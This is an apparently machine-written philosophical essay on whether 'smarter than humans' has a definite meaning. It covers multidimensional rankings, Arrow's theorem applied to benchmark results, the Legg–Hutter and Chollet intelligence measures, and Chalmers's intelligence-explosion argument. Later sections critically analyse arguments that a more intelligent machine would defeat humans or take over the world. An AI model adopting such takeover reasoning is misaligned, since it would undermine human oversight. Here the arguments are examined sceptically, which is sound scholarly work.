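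Felten's ballplayers dominate him in a strong sense, since they are better at every skill, with no ties. If neither side dominates, we need a weighting to get an overall result. A weighting gives each ability a share of the total, and the shares add up to 1. We multiply each mark by its share and add the results.

Suppose a person and two machines take tests in mathematics, writing and household repairs, each marked out of ten.

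| | Mathematics | Writing | Repairs | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine B | 9 | 6 | 2 | 5.67 | 4.2 |
| Machine C | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7.67 | 7 |

Machine C beats the person by four marks in mathematics, three in writing and one in repairs. Its overall lead is a weighted average of those leads, so it is at least one mark whatever the weights. Two people could disagree about whether repairs matter more than writing and still agree that C outranks the person.

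Machine B wins with equal weights and loses when repairs count for three-fifths of the total, but the result doesn't depend on the exact weights. If mathematics and writing count equally, B stays ahead until repairs reach about 45 percent. If repairs count for less than a quarter, B wins however we divide the rest, and if they count for more than four-sevenths, it always loses. People who disagree about the weights can still agree about B if all their weightings give the same result.

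The scale matters as well. If a harsher examiner marked the mathematics papers again and gave both machines 6 instead of 9, while the person kept 5, the order would stay the same. But with equal weights B would now score 4.67 and lose, while C would still win. Dominance depends only on who is ahead on each test, whereas a weighted total also depends on the size of the lead, which the examiner's scale can change.

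Suppose that B's mark for repairs then rises steadily from 2 by one mark a year, while its other marks stay the same. Someone who weights the tests equally will say that B was ahead from the start. Someone who gives repairs three-fifths of the total weight will say that B moved ahead after about sixteen months. After three years B's marks are 9, 6 and 5, so it dominates the person, and anyone who gives mathematics or writing any weight will agree that B is ahead. The date on which B surpasses the person is therefore vague, but for all of these people it is no later than the three-year point.

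D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe the same kind of vagueness in health. They compare Bill, who has excellent joints and a mediocre heart, with a long series of possible Suzys. Every Suzy has somewhat worse joints than Bill, and each has a slightly better heart than the one before. The first Suzy is clearly less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but we can't find the one at which the answer changes. Both "healthier than" and "more intelligent than" are vague because there are several acceptable ways to combine their dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call a comparison determinately true if it holds under every acceptable way of combining them. On the three abilities, "C is more intelligent than the person" is determinately true, but "B is more intelligent than the person" may not be.

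### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A critic could go further and claim that no acceptable way of combining abilities exists at all. The best support for this comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved around 1950 that no method of turning individual preferences into a single social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply the theorem to words by treating each dimension as a voter. For intelligence, the conditions would be:

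- Only the order on each ability counts. We can't say how large a lead is, or compare a lead in mathematics with one in writing.
- The method ranks every pair. If A is at least as intelligent as B, and B as C, then A is at least as intelligent as C.
- It works for every possible combination of results.
- Anyone who is better on every ability is more intelligent overall.
- The comparison between A and B depends only on how A and B do, and not on any third party.
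- No single ability always decides the result.

No method of ranking three or more people or machines by two or more abilities can satisfy all six conditions. If all six applied to "intelligent", we could say that one system was more intelligent than another in some respect, but never overall.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found this problem in published results from a benchmark with questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, they compared three older language models by accuracy, speed and brevity of answers. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. If the majority of measures decides, each model beats one of the others and loses to the other, so none comes first. Gordienko and colleagues searched different sets of three measures for such circles and found them in 51 of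 the 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's position on the three measures avoids circular rankings, but it lets the order of two models depend on which other models are included. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among fifteen models. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. Because Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead overall even though neither model had changed. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects. It would be odd if a claim that a machine has overtaken people could become false because somebody added a worse machine to the comparison.

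### Ways out of the theorem

Because people use words like "intelligent" successfully, D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that at least one of the conditions must not apply, rather than that the words are incoherent. They consider it almost beyond dispute that someone who is better in every respect is better overall, so they question the other conditions instead.

Perhaps the method doesn't have to handle every combination of results. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that we might not worry about a person with superb verbal intelligence and terrible spatial reasoning, because such people are rare. This helps less with machines, since a program that handles only text could easily have that profile. D'Ambrosio and Hedden add that several weaker versions of the requirement to handle every combination also lead to impossibility results.

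Another option is to count whichever is better in most abilities as smarter, and accept that such comparisons can go round in circles. A machine could then be smarter than a person who was smarter than a second machine, which was smarter than the first. A few philosophers accept circles for "better than" in ethics, but most reject them for comparisons of any kind. It would also be hard to say what anyone had learned from being told that the first machine had surpassed the person.

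We could also allow some pairs to have no ranking. If we rank two systems only when one dominates the other, C is above the person, while B and the person are unranked. This rule is safe but leaves too much out. Under it, a champion runner with a stiff thumb wouldn't be healthier than a patient in intensive care with perfect thumbs. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that ordinary comparisons leave so many pairs unranked.

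The last way to avoid the theorem is to count how large a lead is. If one mark in mathematics is comparable with one mark in repairs, a weighted total can satisfy all the other conditions. But "intelligent" is still vague, because its meaning doesn't determine which of the infinitely many possible weightings to use. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think most such words are probably coherent but vague in their comparisons in this way.

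If all the abilities have ratio scales, we can also multiply the marks instead of adding them. The person then gets 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, B 9 × 6 × 2 = 108, and C 9 × 8 × 6 = 432. B beat the person when we added the marks with equal weights, but loses to the person now, because a single low mark reduces a product more than a sum. Someone who thinks that a mind with a serious gap can't be very intelligent has a reason to multiply. C comes first by either method, and by any other in which a higher mark in any ability raises the overall score.

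Real abilities may not even have the same kind of scale. Speed has a ratio scale, since one system can take half as long as another. With novels, we may only be able to say that one is better than another, not how much better. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) discusses an impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya for such mixtures of scales. Putting both abilities on the same kind of scale would mean either wastefully discarding the extra information about speed or arbitrarily inventing numbers for the novels. Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem depends on too restrictive a view of measurement, and that overall comparisons are possible without that view. They offer no formula for these comparisons and doubt that one formula would suit every concept.

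The claim that machines will surpass human intelligence also doesn't require a complete ranking, and there can be a clear winner without one. Gordienko and colleagues examined 80 datasets from a public collection used to test machine-learning methods. In 40 of them, majority comparisons produced a consistent ranking. In another 21, one method beat every other, although the rest of the ranking contained cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

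### Who writes the list

Machine C outranks the person with any weights, but only on the three abilities in the table. If we add a fourth, comforting people, and the person scores 5 and C scores 3, C no longer has dominance. It still wins 6.5 to 5 with equal weights, but loses if comforting people counts for seven-tenths of the total and the other abilities for a tenth each. If we instead remove repairs from the original list, B has dominance over the person, with scores of 9 and 6 against 5 and 5. In both cases, dominance changes even though the machines' abilities stay the same.

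Gordienko and colleagues found that real rankings also depend on which measures are included. Majority comparisons were free of circles every time with three measures of accuracy, but only about 81 percent of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The accuracy measures unsurprisingly agreed, since they differed mainly in how strictly they required an answer to match the expected wording. Choosing nearly identical measures can produce a tidy ranking, but we learn little from it about intelligence as a whole.

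Chalmers and Bostrom's disagreement about speed is also about whether speed belongs on the list. A very fast but otherwise ordinary mind dominates an ordinary person if the list includes speed, and is equal to that person if it doesn't.

One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability, and a critic who lists enough abilities can nearly always find an exception. Einstein probably couldn't have picked up the accent of a new language as well as a toddler can, so even Alexander's clear case isn't dominance. We can still compare the two, because the toddler would come out ahead only if accents counted for more than nearly everything else people use their minds for.

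The same reasoning applies to machines. If the other three abilities count equally, the person outranks C only if comforting people makes up more than 57 percent of intelligence. A critic who denies that C is more intelligent has to defend a figure that high or name other abilities at which C is worse. If the machine comes out ahead under every defensible list of abilities, weighting and formula, "smarter than humans" is definite enough to be true, even though nobody has defined it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who deny that abilities can be weighed non-arbitrarily, still allow for a hypothetical superintelligence with no significant intellectual deficits compared with humans.

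Saying only that a machine like B is smarter than humans leaves out which things it does better and which it does worse. One speaker may be thinking mostly of mathematics and another of repairs, so they can disagree about the statement while accepting every mark in the table. They would do better to say that B is ahead in mathematics and writing and behind in repairs, and then argue about how much repairs matter for the purpose at hand. B's mark for repairs is irrelevant to someone hiring a proofreader but important to someone with a burst pipe.

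## The case for a formal definition of intelligence

If the weight given to each task depends on the purpose, "more intelligent" has as many meanings as there are purposes. Some theorists would avoid this with a formula that fixes the weight of every task in advance and applies to every system that can act. A machine would then surpass a person in intelligence if it scored higher.

The best-known formula comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then express each part of that definition mathematically.

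An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they strongly favour heads, a good player eventually notices and switches to guessing two. Chess or an exam can take the same form, because the environment's rewards define the goal.

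The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
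- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

A row of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it. The shortest program that prints an irregular row of the same length is about as long as the row itself.

Infinitely many environments can't have equal weights that add up to a finite total, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, we answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, starting from k = 1, gives the same four numbers and then 58.

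The score gives sensible results for simple cases. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which action has worked best after each observation scores higher because it exploits regularities in many simple environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

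No computer can run AIXI or calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K) exactly, and nobody knows how humans would score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans might score unimpressively compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. This definition gives an exact meaning to the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence, but they could have done so years ago without anyone being able to tell.

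### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so K is always relative to a reference machine, a universal computer with its own language. Because any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program, switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. Mathematicians therefore call K nearly independent of the machine.

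But a small change in K can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, and agent X is good at A and agent Y at B.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if K is 1 for A and 3 for B | Score if K is 3 for A and 1 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| Agent Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1625 | 0.4625 |

On the first reference machine, A has a weight of 2^(−1), or 0.5, and B has a weight of 2^(−3), or 0.125. X therefore scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625, and Y scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.1625. On the second machine the complexities are swapped, so Y scores 0.4625 and X scores 0.1625. The ranking reverses even though the agents are the same and each complexity changes by only two bits. A change of ten bits would multiply or divide a weight by about a thousand.

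Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be extreme if the reference machine can be any universal computer. Whatever first move AIXI makes, there is an environment that gives no reward forever after that move and the maximum reward forever after any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Under that machine, AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores no more than 0.001, while any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999.

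Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the top as one likes under some choice of reference machine. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter also ruled out the clearest kind of comparison. They proved that when every computable environment is included, no agent can do at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads both of them to that situation, then rewards one for ever and gives the other nothing. Every person therefore outscores every machine in some environment, and so does an agent that does nothing. This result depends on including every computable environment, which Legg and Hutter did to avoid favouring any species or culture.

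### Defences of the score

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. A principled way of excluding them would help. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by the physicist Markus Müller, who let universal machines simulate one another at random, with easier simulations more likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over the machines, but no such distribution exists. One could instead require a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one, but the choice of standard would still need to be made.

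Later work defends the choice of reference machine mainly in the theory of prediction, where simplicity weights serve as a predictor's starting beliefs. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that changing the reference machine alters the constants in a guarantee about average prediction error, but not its form. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) reports the usual reply that predictors with different reference machines converge as they see more data. Evidence gradually corrects a predictor's bad starting beliefs, but the weights in the Legg–Hutter score stay the same however much data the agents see.

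*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes another common practice, relying only on results that hold for every universal machine. This works well for many theorems about complexity, but it would allow hardly any ranking of agents. If two agents behave differently, each does better than the other in some environment, and a suitable reference machine can give either environment nearly all the weight.

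A more workable defence is to agree on one reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), which is also about prediction, suggests a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would settle on because it stands out. We chose the metre by agreement too, but switching from metres to feet never changes which of two planks is longer, whereas switching reference machines can change which of two agents is more intelligent. An agreement would give everyone the same ranking, but no reason to think it was better than the ranking from another machine.

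### Whether simple worlds deserve more weight

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the appeal to simplicity. They like judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but they know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely to be real. Particles combine into planets and people combine into firms, so the world contains both simple and complex things. People also disagree greatly about what counts as simple, and superintelligent machines might too. Dominitz and Manski accept that researchers can have practical reasons to prefer simple algorithms, such as saving computing time, but those reasons are not evidence that simpler worlds are more likely.

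The complaint that simplicity is vague is only partly fair to Legg and Hutter, whose measure of intelligence is exact once someone has fixed the reference machine. There is also a mathematical reason to give sufficiently complex environments little weight. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so if the weights have a finite total, all but finitely many environments must have tiny weights. But this doesn't settle the weights of the simpler environments, which determine most of the score.

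In decision theory, we discard any option that another option dominates, but there is usually no single best choice among the rest. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

Their main example is missing data. In July 2025, about 67 percent of households answered a large American labour survey. Suppose half of those households own a car. The true share among all households could be anywhere from about 34 percent, if none of the households that didn't answer owns one, to about 67 percent, if all of them do. A bigger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range. A cleverer analyst could narrow it only with a different kind of data or an assumption about the missing households. A person and a machine could make different assumptions, and their answers alone wouldn't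 show which was more intelligent.

### From a definition to a test

Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but people can still use the definition to know what their tests should detect. If we defined randomness by a particular set of tests, someone could build a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern.

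A test could sample environments at random and weight the results by complexity, replacing K with a computable measure that also accounts for a program's running time. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo used such a measure in the C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe as the only usable test derived from a formal definition by 2007. It contains puzzles like those in an IQ test, each with a calculated complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m", has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which continues with "g", has a complexity of 12. The test gave plausible results when people took it. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that it only measures prediction, while success in the world also requires action.

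*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) finds that Legg and Hutter provide no concrete, computable family of tasks with an explicit notion of difficulty. It offers a small family of tasks built from combinations of rules, and sets their difficulty by which rules, and how many, the system doesn't see in training. This makes difficulty measurable, but only within a family of tasks that researchers picked.

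### Knowing the answer or learning it

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. A developer can make a program skilled at a known task by building in the answers or by supplying unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

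Chollet's formula multiplies the skill a system reaches on a task by the task's generalization difficulty, then divides the result by the sum of the system's priors and experience. Priors are how much of the shortest solution the system already contains when it starts. Experience is how much relevant new information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still to be worked out, given what the system started with and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. The score is an average over many tasks, each weighted by its value to whoever is measuring.

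Suppose two programs play a large set of card games. One, called Ready, contains a huge table of good moves for every game. The other, Learner, starts with little knowledge and often loses at first. Assume that each game has a value of 1 and that, on the chosen reference machine, the programs' advantages over each other in all other environments cancel out.

| | Average reward | Final skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Chollet's ratio |
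|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Learner | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Ready has the higher Legg–Hutter score because it collects more reward. Learner scores far higher on Chollet's measure, with 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9, compared with 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.05 for Ready. Both definitions favour fast learners, because a slow learner also collects less reward in Legg and Hutter's environments. They differ in how they treat knowledge that a system has from the start. Legg and Hutter considered the objection that a huge look-up table could earn a high score, and answered, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient".

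Machines and people could differ in a similar way. A program trained on most of what people have written might outperform us on nearly every task and still need far more examples than a child to learn a new one. A definition based on performance would then support the claim that machines surpass human intelligence, while one based on learning efficiency wouldn't, even though both are exact. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, and that learning-based definitions can be so narrow that they measure only aptitude for one type of puzzle, such as those in Chollet's own ARC-AGI tests. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a written dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

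Chollet thinks that a measure of intelligence has to refer to a chosen range of tasks, and he recommends the range that matters to people. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale, and he doesn't claim that his own definition is the only correct one. His formula also assumes a fixed universal machine, and he calls the value of each task subjective. For a fair comparison, he would have a person and a machine start with similar knowledge, learn the same tasks and reach the same level of skill. Whichever needed less experience would be the more intelligent. We could run this experiment for a handful of tasks, but the result would depend on which tasks we chose and what we counted as similar knowledge.

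### Two definitions from 2026

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) defines a system's "intelligence density" as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its full description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. A logic gate with two possible outputs and a four-bit description has a density of 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about seven bits each, so its density is only about 0.01. A short program that multiplies numbers of any length has a much higher density, because its description stays the same size while the number of outputs grows without limit. Choi says that the program knows multiplication, while the table has only memorised some of it.

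Choi also considers a table with a reply for every possible conversation of 100 words. Its density would be about 10^(−400), effectively zero, no matter how good its replies were. Legg and Hutter would judge the same table only by its results.

A larger AI model could be better at everything and still count as less intelligent, because a system that doubles in size has to square its number of independent outputs to keep the same density. Density also depends on the domain and the level of description. A brain described by its synapses has a different density from the same brain described by its molecules. Choi regards this as correct because intelligence always relates to some domain. If so, the claim that "machines are more intelligent than humans" is incomplete until the speaker names a domain and a level.

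Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. The second part is needed because a weather model can forecast rain better than any person but doesn't benefit from the forecast. To compare a person with a program, though, we would have to decide which predictions matter and what counts as a benefit to a program.

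Chen judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good replacement for an everyday concept should be similar to the original, exact, fruitful for science and simple. When zoologists replaced an old idea of fish that included whales with a narrower one, the new concept was less similar to the original but more useful. Carnap thought such replacements are more or less satisfactory and that it makes little sense to call them right or wrong.

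Of these criteria, exactness is easy to meet. Chen notes that we could define intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact but has nothing to do with what people mean by the word. The formal definitions are much closer to the everyday idea, and they show that the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence can have a definite meaning. But they give it several definite meanings, each of which depends on a choice of reference machine, task values or level of description that the mathematics doesn't settle. People who used to argue about weights will now argue about these choices, but they can at least work out which ones would reverse a given ranking, as with agents X and Y.

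### A guide with a date attached

Legg and Hutter now use the score more loosely. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report they co-wrote, calls its use of the score "not literal" and uses it to show that intelligence could be a continuum with AIXI at the far end. AGI and superintelligence can then be regions on that continuum without precise borders. For everyday purposes, one could restrict the environments to tasks of human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the theorems that make AIXI the ideal. The report mentions a gentler way to focus on the world we live in, which is to choose a reference machine on which relevant worlds are simple. This makes use of the same freedom that Leike and Hutter found so damaging.

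The report also explains that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with the method for training a language model. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. The same distinction matters for people. A newborn and an engineer have very different amounts of knowledge, so anyone who reports a score for "humans" has to specify which of them it describes.

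*From AGI to ASI* sets a concrete bar for superintelligence that doesn't mention environments or bits and is far more demanding than beating the best individual human. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten, and do all this on virtually all tasks of human interest.

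Like Bostrom's human baseline, this standard is tied to a date, because people can do more as tools and textbooks improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the work. According to the report, experts limited to the technology of 2010 couldn't do that within ten years.

The report considers instead defining superintelligence as the point at which adding a large group of people to the system no longer improves its results. This definition would not need a date, but it could be much harder to meet, because people who work with AI may go on contributing long after AI working alone outperforms them. The report also warns that people might misread this definition to mean that humans were obsolete, when people would still be needed to get results that people find worthwhile.

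Nobody can run the full comparison, because ten thousand experts working for ten years would put in 100,000 years of labour on one problem, and the definition covers virtually all problems. In some fields, the historical record is a rough substitute. The report mentions OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, which mathematicians had failed to settle with the tools of 2010. But those mathematicians never worked as a coordinated group of tens of thousands, and success in mathematics is little evidence of an ability to run a hospital. People can also still disagree about which tasks a machine may fail under "virtually all". The year 2010 is arbitrary too, but anyone who prefers 2020 can ask which of the machine's wins would still count with that date.

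## The case for naming a capacity or an effect instead

Another way to deal with the word "intelligence" is to drop it and say which ability will grow or what will happen as a result. Chalmers shows how this could work for the argument that there will be an intelligence explosion. He first states the argument in terms of intelligence. "AI", "AI+" and "AI++" again stand for machines at, above and far above the human level.

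1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes there are no "defeaters", such as nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, which would stop people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

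Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise requires a method of building AI that people can extend. Programmers can improve almost any program, whereas having babies, the usual way of making a human-level mind, is hard to improve. The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

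Whether that thesis is true depends on the scale. Suppose each machine designs a successor with twice its own score, so the scores run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If we count doublings instead, the same machines score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Every step doubles the score on the first scale, but the last step on the second raises it by only a third. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, but the critics find that idea too vague.

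### An explosion without "intelligence"

He then restates the argument without the word "intelligence". It needs a capacity, G, that helps a system create other systems with more of G. It also needs a capacity that people care about, H, which rises if G rises far enough.

Write G(x) for the amount of G that a system x has, and G′(x) for the highest amount of G in any system that x could create. The argument then makes three assumptions:

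- G′(us) > G(us). We can create a system with more G than we have.
- If G(a) > G(b), then G′(a) ÷ G′(b) ≥ G(a) ÷ G(b). A system with 10 percent more G than another can create successors with at least 10 percent more G than the other's.
- For any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it.

Suppose people have a G of 100 and can create a machine with a G of 110. If each machine can create another with a G at least 10 percent higher than its own, the next two will have at least 121 and 133.1, and the 49th will have more than a hundred times the human level. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the percentage gain doesn't shrink, although this only has to hold for one type of machine and for as many generations as the speaker's conclusion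 needs.

The link between G and H can be loose. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some particular reasoning ability for H. It is even enough for G to improve the ability to create systems with H. For example, better programmers might be better at creating happy machines, even if they aren't happier themselves. Whether an explosion in G would also bring better science, deadlier weapons or world peace is a separate question for each.

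### Skill at AI research

Pigliucci complained that G was left entirely unspecified, so suppose it is skill at AI research. We could give a person, a team and a program the same computers, data and budget for a year and compare the AI systems they build. As in chess, the result would determine how much each skill counts, so a talent for ideas would matter only as far as it led to a better system.

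But somebody has to score the systems. Since G is skill at AI research, the score should be how good the new system is at building a further system, which would have to be scored the same way, and so on. A fixed set of research problems would end the regress, but people would have to choose the problems. They would still dispute the weights, but only for the skills used in AI research rather than for the whole of human thought.

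The rest of the argument is empirical.

| What the argument needs | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A common scale | People and programs rank alike on different sets of research problems | The ranking changes with the choice of problems |
| Machines that surpass us at AI research | Programs alone build better systems than a laboratory's whole staff with the same resources | Programs speed up the staff but can't replace them |
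| Proportionate gains | Each generation improves on the last by at least as large a percentage | The percentages shrink |
| A link to other abilities | Better research programs are also better at science or persuasion, or build systems that are | The gains stay within AI research |
| Continued effort | Laboratories or machines keep building successors | Money or energy runs out, or governments stop the work |

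Chalmers calls failures in the last three rows structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles, respectively. He considers manifestation obstacles the most serious, and thinks that if an intelligence explosion is halted, the most likely reason is that people or machines don't want it. Evaluators have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but a speedup with people still involved doesn't show that machines could do the work alone.

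Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also turns the argument into a question about returns, asking how much a system gains by investing in better thinking and whether it can reinvest that gain in thinking better still. *New report*, the post that announced the paper, suggests that the growth of our ancestors' brains is evidence that extra brain size brought increasing returns in evolutionary fitness. Whether extra computing power brings increasing returns in AI research is a different question, and Yudkowsky presents the returns on such investments as an open problem.

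Naming a capacity makes the explosion argument clearer, but it also limits the conclusion. If every row of the table holds for AI research and science, machines will surpass us in those fields. We can't conclude that they will also surpass us at raising children or writing comedy unless someone shows that those abilities improve too.

### What the word can hide

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that talk of "intelligence" makes an intelligence explosion seem easier than it would be. In "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), he imagines that somebody discovers a grand theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier and better at improving the theory. Soon this person can take over the world, and everyone else has to hope that the person is very nice. Hanania reads the piece aloud to Hanson in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*.

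The parody's point is that "better" describes what we want, and the things we want have no common cause that anyone could strengthen. In the interview, Hanson asks whether intelligence has such a cause, a "knob" that somebody could turn. He accepts that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, perhaps because their brains are bigger or faster. Intelligence is therefore a less empty idea than betterness. But Hanson says that if intelligence means the ability to do many mental tasks, Walmart has more of it than any person, and Walmart improves itself only slowly. He also argues that since doubling the number of researchers wouldn't double economic growth, doubling their speed wouldn't either.

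Hanson also thinks that most useful knowledge is specific. Someone who runs a coal plant needs to know a little thermodynamics and a lot about that plant's pipes and staff. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that intelligence likewise consists of many tools, none of them fully general. The best reply is that AI developers seem to have found a general way to increase intelligence. As Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten, more data and computing power have improved many abilities in the same models. That supports the idea that these abilities have a common cause, but not the further claim that a machine could keep improving them by itself.

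Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces Hanson's fullest case, which gives fifteen reasons to doubt that one small team's AI could overtake the rest of the world economy within days or months. Hanson uses "smarter" to mean better at a wide range of mental tasks with fixed resources. One of his reasons is that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and another is that intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other work. Muehlhauser agreed with a commenter that Hanson's citations were much weaker than his assertions. The claim Hanson disputes is also narrower than Chalmers's conclusion, which allows decades for each step and doesn't require a single team to win.

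### Two meanings in one argument

Vinding (2017) argues in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* that people confuse cognitive abilities with the ability to achieve goals. To the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions, he replies that a clever person without arms or legs could do nothing about a lion. Humans gained their advantage through hands, voices and upright walking as well as brains that can acquire culture.

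The confusion can make a weak argument look strong:

1. Machines will be more intelligent than humans.
2. Anything more intelligent than humans will defeat them when their goals conflict.
3. So machines will defeat humans when their goals conflict.

If "intelligent" refers to cognitive abilities, machines' good results in mathematics and programming are evidence for the first premise. But then the second premise is doubtful, because winning a conflict also takes money, allies and physical means. If "intelligent" means able to achieve goals even against opposition, the second premise is nearly true by definition, but results in mathematics are only weak evidence for the first. Each premise seems obvious under a different meaning of the word, and the conclusion follows only if both premises use the same meaning.

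A person can also be intelligent in one sense but not the other. A comment in *disentangling competence and intelligence* points out that a weak-willed person may be highly intelligent and still bad at achieving goals. Vinding mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly asked why the bombs shouldn't fall today rather than tomorrow, and doubts that putting him in charge would have been a good way to take over the world.

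We can repair the argument by adding a premise that connects the two meanings, such as that a machine far better than people at science and planning could also acquire the money and allies it needs. In Chalmers's version, this is the link from G to H, which he treats as a substantive question. Defenders of "intelligence" can also adopt Legg and Hutter's definition, which is about achieving goals, but then they need evidence of how well machines achieve goals as well as exam results.

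Vinding prefers to drop the word "intelligence" and say that people achieve goals with a large set of tools, including the brain. He compares general measures of intelligence to a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what it produces. GDP is a single number that predicts a lot, but it results from countless separate things, and we don't seem to fear that it will suddenly start growing explosively at a certain level.

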